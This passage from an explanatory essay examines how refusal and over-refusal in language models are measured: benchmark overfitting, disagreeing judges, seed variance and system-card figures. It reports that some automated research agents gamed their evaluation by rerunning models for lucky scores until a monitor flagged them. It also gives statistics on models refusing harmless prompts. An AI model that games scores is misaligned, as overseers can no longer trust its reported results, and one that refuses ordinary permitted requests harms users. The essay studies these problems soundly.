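In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran such searches on a large scale as part of Anthropic's fellows programme. They used agents built on the language model Claude Opus 4.8 to improve small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks.

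For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier results, wrote a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, which it used to plan its next method. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but could not see the test prompts. They also knew that the researchers would retest their methods on a hidden benchmark, but not which one. For jailbreaks, the agents optimised scores on HarmBench and two kinds of attack from JailbreakBench, and the hidden benchmark was StrongREJECT.

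The main score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

For example, a model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half of the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one benchmark shows no improvement. This makes it harder to get a high combined score by doing very well on one benchmark and neglecting the others.

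The agents raised the combined score on all ten failures, and on sycophancy the best method closed 26.4% of the gap. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If the methods had no effect there, ten successes out of ten would happen only about once in a thousand attempts. Some hidden benchmarks were more demanding than others. The hidden test for power seeking used new games from a benchmark that the agents had already optimised, while the one for prompt injection (hiding instructions in the data that a model processes) used a new setting where the model uses tools.

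The researchers then ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one language model, here Claude Sonnet 4.6, invents scenarios and talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

For deception and prompt injection, the researchers also audited lower-ranked methods. The next table shows the results for three-turn conversations.

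| Position in the agents' ranking | Deception, audit score | Prompt injection, audit score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Moving from the middle of the ranking to the top raised the tuned score but had little effect on the audits. On deception, the top method did slightly worse than the middle one, though the difference was well within the margin of error. The later stages of the search may have produced mostly lucky scores or improvements specific to the benchmarks. Or real progress may have continued more slowly, and four methods per failure were too few to detect it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not decide between these explanations.

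### Larger models and human researchers

To test whether the methods work at a larger scale, the researchers retrained models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. The gains on the hidden benchmark persisted. This test is slightly less independent because the researchers had picked each method from the leading candidates by its score on that benchmark, which they acknowledge served as a validation set. The Petri audits are a cleaner test because the researchers had not used them for any selection in the main experiments. The larger models also scored at or below their untrained versions in these audits.

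The study also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year. These participants submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison favoured the agents, which could try again after every result, whereas the human researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability checks. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which the researchers point out biases it upwards. For a rough estimate of this bias, suppose the methods were equally good, the original score was 50%, and the combined score was a simple average over four benchmarks of 200 prompts.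 With a correlation of 0.75, the winner would appear to close nearly five percentage points more of the gap than it really did.

Some agents exploited this bias deliberately. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of these involved rerunning the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One rerun reached the top three in its ranking, but none was among the methods that the researchers reported. Hiding the test prompts cannot prevent this, because an agent needs only the score to benefit from luck. The Ladder's rule of ignoring small improvements would have made lucky reruns less rewarding.

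### Optimising one benchmark

The most informative result for refusal training comes from a follow-up in which the agents optimised for a single benchmark. On prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it was tuned for. On two related benchmarks that the agents had not optimised for, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap on the other by 11.9%.

The researchers repeated this with jailbreaks on Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. Three teams of eight agents each optimised one benchmark. This time the researchers applied an over-refusal gate, which rejected any method that made the model answer too few harmless prompts.

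| Benchmark optimised | Gap closed by the median agent's best method | Gap closed by methods the gate accepted | Gap closed by methods the gate rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% | 28.6% | 80.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% | Not reported | Not reported |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% | 43.1% | 95.2% |

Almost none of the improvement carried over to three other scores, including the share of harmless prompts answered. For each team's winner, the average change across the three was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1, with one score rising and the other two falling.

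These results are examples of benchmark-specific fit, because a method that closes most of the gap on a benchmark has changed how the model responds to that kind of prompt. Luck in picking the best method has far too small an effect to explain them. The results resemble the VQA-CP case much more than the classifier experiment. A validation split of HarmBench would probably have confirmed the gain on HarmBench but not predicted the result on StrongREJECT.

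The main runs suggest that optimising several different benchmarks helps. The agents in those runs had to improve results on three kinds of jailbreak at once, and the best method also improved results on the hidden benchmark. The comparison is not exact, since the single-benchmark teams had more agents. The researchers also found that how much the gains carried over depended on which benchmark the agents optimised, and this is hard to predict. They recommend optimising as many benchmarks as possible.

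### The checks on over-refusal

The table also shows why a search on harmful prompts needs an over-refusal check. On HarmBench and StrongREJECT, the methods that the gate rejected closed about two to three times as much of the gap as the methods it accepted, but one of the rejected models answered only 6% of harmless prompts.

It is less clear how much over-refusal influenced the main results. In describing the main runs, the researchers name only three benchmarks for rejecting methods: MMLU for knowledge, GSM8K for mathematics and IFEval for following instructions. None contains canary prompts. However, they describe the over-refusal gate in the jailbreak follow-up as unchanged, which suggests that the main jailbreak run had one too. The jailbreak audit instructions also prohibit rewarding blanket refusal of harmless requests.

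Even where a gate existed, it allowed considerable over-refusal. In the jailbreak follow-up, a model could pass by answering only 58% of harmless prompts. The capability checks were similarly lenient. They rejected a method only if its confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's, so with 200 to 300 test questions, a method could pass despite a drop of up to about 11 points. IFEval scores fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including the one for jailbreaks. Giving up some helpfulness often improves the safety score, so a search that tries 150 methods will tend to find those that give up as much as the checks permit.

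The researchers used explicit over-refusal checks when they moved to larger models. In one experiment, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. The agents tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours, and the researchers rejected any that increased refusals of harmless requests. The best result was an alignment score of 65% in the Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released model. Unlike in the main experiments, the audits also guided the search, so the 65% is a tuned score and the true gap may be more than seven points.

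## Whether scores carry over to other benchmarks and scorers

The agents that optimised a single jailbreak benchmark gained almost nothing on the others. Researchers also compare finished models across benchmarks, which takes fewer resources than running a search but gives weaker evidence about tuning. A gap between two scores may come from tuning, the difficulty of the prompts, their topics or the scorer. Outsiders also seldom know which prompts a developer used to choose its settings. These comparisons are most useful when they hold some of the possible causes fixed.

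### One model on four benchmarks

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models with downloadable weights on XSTest, OR-Bench, ToxiGen and BOLD. ToxiGen contains hateful and harmless statements about demographic groups, and BOLD contains open-ended prompts about groups of people, based on Wikipedia. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, labelled every response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer.

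The paper's XSTest rates appear to contain an error. Every rate is a whole multiple of 1/450, and XSTest has 450 prompts, 250 safe and 200 unsafe. The confidence intervals, however, fit a sample of 250. The researchers seem to have counted refusals of safe prompts and divided by the total number of prompts. Dividing by 250 instead raises Llama-3-8B's over-refusal rate from 4.2% to 7.6%. It also reverses the gap between XSTest and OR-Bench for six models. Of the 22 models in the paper's full table, 14 refuse more on OR-Bench before the correction. After it, seven do, 14 refuse more on XSTest, and one has the same rate on both.

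The next table shows over-refusal rates for three generations of one model family, with the XSTest rates corrected.

| Benchmark | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 8.9% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| XSTest | 17.6% | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| OR-Bench | 10.4% | 11.1% | 3.7% |
| ToxiGen | 6.6% | 17.1% | 8.6% |

Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, over-refusal fell by more than half on BOLD and XSTest, hardly changed on OR-Bench, and rose to about 2.5 times its earlier level on ToxiGen. Neither the scorer nor difficulty alone can explain these differences, because the scorer was the same throughout and a model that simply refused less would do so on every benchmark.

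Meta released Llama 3 after XSTest came out, so tuning against XSTest could have produced this pattern. So could training data that taught the model to handle words with two meanings but made it more likely to refuse harmless prompts about ethnic and religious groups. The scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, though topic clearly matters within ToxiGen, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people, nearly twice its overall rate.

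Models' rankings carry over between benchmarks better than their refusal rates do. Across the 22 rows, the rank correlation between over-refusal on OR-Bench and on XSTest is about 0.76. Either benchmark would therefore separate very cautious models from very permissive ones, but neither predicts the other's rate well. Teuken-7B, a European model, refused 4.6% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench and 20.0% on XSTest, while Airavata-7B, an Indian model, refused 40.7% on OR-Bench and 2.8% on XSTest. The scorer's instructions count an evasive answer as a refusal, so some of Airavata's refusals may be failures to understand the question.

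Airavata also affects what Al Hasan and Biswas call their most fundamental result, a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and harmful compliance across models. They conclude that the two failures are effectively independent, which seems to contradict the trade-off described in earlier sections. The OR-Bench columns of their table give a similar correlation of −0.02, but excluding Airavata changes it to −0.38, so the remaining models that refuse more harmless prompts tend to comply with fewer harmful ones. Even a true correlation of zero across models would not rule out a trade-off within each model, because different developers' models lie on different trade-off curves, while changing the balance weight mostly moves one model along its own curve.

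### Reversals without any safety tuning

Scores can disagree even when nobody has tuned the model on a safety benchmark. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on harmless data such as school mathematics, science questions and general instructions. They then gave the models 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources and labelled the responses with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta.

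After training on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B gave far fewer harmful responses than the starting model on SORRY-Bench, but more on BeaverTails-Intent. Whether mathematics training appears to have made the model safer therefore depends on which benchmark a researcher uses. The same classifier scored the responses to both, and the training had no safety objective that could have fitted either benchmark, so the opposite results must come from the prompts or from chance.

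The two sets of prompts differ in several ways, and the experiment does not test which difference matters. SORRY-Bench has 440 requests in 44 categories, including some for unqualified medical or legal advice. BeaverTails-Intent has 500 requests that a language model classified as clearly harmful in intent, and the model's classifications matched human judgement on 78 of 100 prompts.

Combining the benchmarks hides the reversal. Over all 1,840 prompts, the most accurate GSM8K version of the model gave harmful responses to 6.9%, compared with 5.1% for the starting model. These averages depend on how many prompts come from each source. BeaverTails-Eval, another set from the same collection, supplies 700, while XSTest supplies only 200.

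Refusal training can produce equally uneven results. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), Nguyen, Dras and Naseem used three methods to train three base models to refuse harmful requests. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on written answers, the second added reasoning that explains why a request is safe or harmful, and the third used preference pairs. The table shows the results for two of the models.

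| Model and training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference pairs | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, preference pairs | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

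Adding reasoning to Llama's training examples reduced successful attacks on StrongREJECT by about four fifths but made little difference on WildJailbreak. In terms of the earlier threshold example, this model's estimated distance between harmful and harmless prompts is 1.7 with StrongREJECT and 0.3 with WildJailbreak.

The choice of benchmark could also change which training method a developer prefers. On Qwen, the versions trained with reasoning and with preference pairs have almost the same attack success on StrongREJECT, so a developer would favour reasoning for its lower over-refusal rate. On WildJailbreak, preference training halves the number of successful attacks, so the developer has to weigh fewer successful attacks against more over-refusal. The preference-trained models were also trained on a different selection of prompts, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the method.

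### One request in several wordings

A score can also depend on the wording of each request. To study paraphrases, Anonto and colleagues generated five variants of each of 2,000 prompts and kept the variants that passed automatic checks on meaning, wording and harmlessness. They compared each prompt the model refused with the five most similar prompts it accepted. Their "confusion score" combines differences in token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), token probabilities and the model's overall uncertainty about the text. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts whose score reaches a cut-off.

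| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Confusion rate | Average confusion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% | 0.737 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 20.7% | 0.715 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% | 0.670 |

The three models have nearly the same over-refusal rate, but their confusion rates differ by a factor of up to 100.

The size of this difference depends partly on the cut-off. The published averages and spreads are consistent with a cut-off near 0.75, which is just above Mistral 7B's average and more than two standard deviations above Qwen's. With that cut-off, a gap of about 10% in the average score produces a hundredfold gap in the rate.

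The score is also hard to interpret as a measure of inconsistency. It rises as the tokens in the refused and accepted prompts become less alike, so refusing a prompt almost identical to an accepted one can produce a low score. The share of paraphrase groups with both a refusal and an answer would be easier to interpret, though some of these differences in response might still be justified, because some variants replaced a word with a harsher one.

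XSTest and OR-Bench score each request in only one wording. A new tuning setting might therefore get a model to answer a few borderline prompts it used to refuse, even though it still refuses the same requests when they are worded differently.

Results on single prompts may also fail to predict results in conversations. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) used language models to draft 340 safe prompts of 12 types, then filtered and corrected them by hand. With some help from AI, they also designed 30 scenarios, such as a magical world or a translation task, each containing 20 prompts that are safe in that context. They labelled the responses by hand. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused only 3.9% of the single prompts, but it fully complied with an average of only a little over 60% of the scenario prompts. Many of the scenario prompts would be unsafe on their own, so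 the lower compliance may reflect harder judgements as well as the longer context.

Refusals of the single prompts again varied with topic. Qwen2-VL, a model that also processes images, fully refused 12 of the 25 questions about historical events and none of the 25 requests for definitions. A benchmark with more history questions would have given it a higher over-refusal rate. Qwen2-VL's overall rate is uncertain because it is 27.4% in the paper's table but 57.2% in the text.

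### The same training run twice

Some of the disagreement between scores is chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on harmless instructions, repeating each run with five random seeds, and tested 150 saved versions on SORRY-Bench. In the most extreme case, two 1-billion-parameter Llama models fine-tuned for four epochs with identical data and settings complied with 73% and 82% of the harmful requests, a difference of about 40 of the 440 prompts.

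The gap between that pair was the widest among about 40 sets of five runs. But a developer who trains each configuration only once cannot know whether a good score came from a lucky seed. Scores also varied across repeated tests of a single saved model when it sampled its answers at random, and they varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. For the Llama models, a higher sampling temperature, which makes answers more random, raised harmful compliance on average, but the ranges overlapped so much that a single run could have shown the opposite. Published benchmarks have used temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0.

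The studies by Fraser and Vishnubhotla come from overlapping teams at Canada's National Research Council, but their results on longer training differ. In the earlier study, harmful compliance rose or stayed level with more epochs. In the later one, harmfulness usually rose at first and then fell. Different scorers may explain part of this. The earlier study measures how often the model fulfils a request, while the later one mainly measures how often the response is harmful. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both scorers to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on general instructions, compliance rose between the first and last epochs while harmfulness fell.

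Both measurements can be correct. A model may respond to a request for hate speech with something harmless, which counts as compliance but not as harm. Fraser and colleagues give an example from one of their Llama models.

### Two language models as judges

Al Hasan and Biswas had a second language model, Qwen2.5-32B, label the same responses. The correlation between the two judges' results was 0.990 for over-refusal rates but only 0.356 for harmful compliance rates. For Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, the over-refusal rates were 8.6% and 8.7%, while the harmful compliance rates were 0.11% and 1.12%. Whether the model met a 1% limit on harmful compliance would therefore depend on the judge.

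Cohen's kappa is better evidence than correlation that the two judges agree on over-refusal. It measures agreement on individual responses beyond what chance would produce, and it was 0.847, where 1 is complete agreement. A high correlation does not prove that two judges agree on the refusal rate, because the correlation would still be perfect if one always counted half as many refusals as the other.

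The low correlation on harmful compliance may partly reflect how little the models differ. According to the first judge, no model gave a harmful answer on BOLD, and 19 of the 22 did so less than 1% of the time on ToxiGen. When scores are this close, a few borderline answers can change the ranking. Most of the disagreements involved partial help or answers that began with a warning.

One of the researchers also hand-labeled 50 XSTest responses on which, according to the paper, the judges disagreed. The human label matched the Llama judge in 47 cases and the Qwen judge in 41. A person can agree with only one of two judges that give different labels, so the matches should total at most 50, not 88. The judges must therefore have agreed on at least 38 of the responses, unless the researchers counted matches on a coarser scale, such as safe against unsafe. The check suggests that both judges are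 fairly accurate, but it cannot show which one to trust on the hard cases.

Judges can also fail when training changes the form of the answers. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen models on multiple-choice questions, the models often answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these letters unsafe. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the measured harmfulness rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. With SafeLoRA, a method designed to preserve safety during fine-tuning, the rate was 5.8%. Part of this 43-point difference is probably better coherence that the classifier counted as safety. The researchers recommend measuring the answers' fluency as well as their safety.

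### What a phrase list does to a chosen setting

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) checked a phrase-based refusal scorer against a separate judge on 160 responses, half of them refusals.

| | Listed phrase found | No listed phrase found |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, according to the judge | 46 | 34 |
| Not a refusal | 1 | 79 |

Of the 47 responses the list flagged as refusals, 46 were refusals, a precision of 97.9%. But the list found only 46 of the 80 refusals, a recall of 57.5%. It missed responses that declined indirectly, for example by objecting that a request perpetuated a stereotype. With only 80 refusals in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 47% to 68%.

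The researchers used the list to choose steering coefficients. They tried a series of values up to 20 and recorded the smallest one that raised the refusal rate by at least ten percentage points. If the model truly refuses a share r of the prompts, this list should report about

0.575 × r + 0.0125 × (1 − r),

where 0.0125 is the one false alarm in 80. Each additional true refusal adds only about 0.56 to the count, so the measured rate rises by ten points only when the true rate has risen by about 18. The selected coefficient will often be too high. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this.

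The same error would loosen a cap on over-refusal. A developer who accepted any setting with a measured over-refusal rate below 10% could accept a true rate of up to 15.6%. On harmful prompts, a model that refused 95% of requests would appear to refuse only 55%, which might also lead the developer to choose stronger refusal.

These calculations assume that the list misses the same share of refusals at every strength, which is unlikely. Agreement with the judge fell to 60% at a coefficient of 10 and 50% at 20, where the steered model often repeated itself. Recall may also differ on other models and on harmless prompts.

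A phrase list can show an improvement where none exists if its recall differs between two settings. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 harmless prompts both before and after a round of training. Before training, 27 of the refusals contain a listed phrase. Afterwards, only 15 do, because the model more often explains its objection without using one. The measured over-refusal rate falls from 27% to 15%, although the model still refuses the same 30 prompts. A developer who used this score to choose a setting would be selecting for wording that the list misses.

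A scorer that matches stock refusal phrases can count a refusal without them as compliance. This error is especially likely with methods that remove those phrases from the training data, as in *Refuse without Refusal*. The scorer can also count a useful partial answer as a refusal because it contains "I cannot".

Nguyen and colleagues measured harmful compliance with a classifier but over-refusal with string matching. On Gemma-2-9B, adding reasoning to the training examples lowered measured over-refusal on XSTest from 36.0% to 0.8%. Some of that drop might come from refusals worded in ways that string matching misses, because the reasoning changes how the model's answers read. However, string matching still found refusals on 42.8% of the safe prompts for the Llama model trained the same way, so it can detect at least some refusals in this style. Someone would have to read a sample of Gemma's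 answers to find out whether the wording contributed to the drop.

### Refusal figures in system cards

Developers of commercial models report refusal figures in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. By 2025, the standard tests had become too easy. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that violated the company's usage policy, up from 97.27% for its predecessor. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on a later card, that figure reached 99.78% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests, compared with 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference of about two refusals per 1,000 prompts.

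These rates are far below most OR-Bench rates, probably because OR-Bench's prompts are rewritten from toxic ones and still resemble them. By early 2026, Anthropic had added harder experimental sets of both violating and benign requests.

OpenAI has also moved to harder tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports results on "Production Benchmarks", which represent difficult conversations from real use of OpenAI's products. The main measure is the share of responses that OpenAI's policies allow. A separate chart plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and OpenAI states that Astra improves on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in both. If so, Astra has a better trade-off curve on these prompts.

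But the way OpenAI built the test favours the new model. It chose prompts that its existing models did not yet handle well, so Astra would probably score somewhat better even if it were no better overall. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its jailbreak tests, where attacks designed to beat earlier models lower those models' scores. To check whether Astra's robustness carries over, OpenAI generated half of those attacks with a system that had not supplied any training data. This guards against overfitting to the training attacks, but older models are still at a disadvantage.

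Outsiders have little chance of reproducing the production figures, because the test conversations are based on private user data and OpenAI ran the model without the product's additional safeguards. Someone who tests the product with public prompts is therefore testing a different system on a different benchmark. OpenAI also warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, and that readers should generally not compare scores from different cards directly.

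Developers sometimes publish results unfavourable to their models. In cybersecurity tests with its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Here too, readers depend on Anthropic's own prompts and scoring.

An outside body could test a model for over-refusal using its own scorer and a private set of harmless prompts. Anthropic has arranged similar outside testing for cyberattacks. Before releasing Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it gave an early version to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which tested the model's ability to carry out such attacks. Anthropic printed the institute's findings word for word in the system card.
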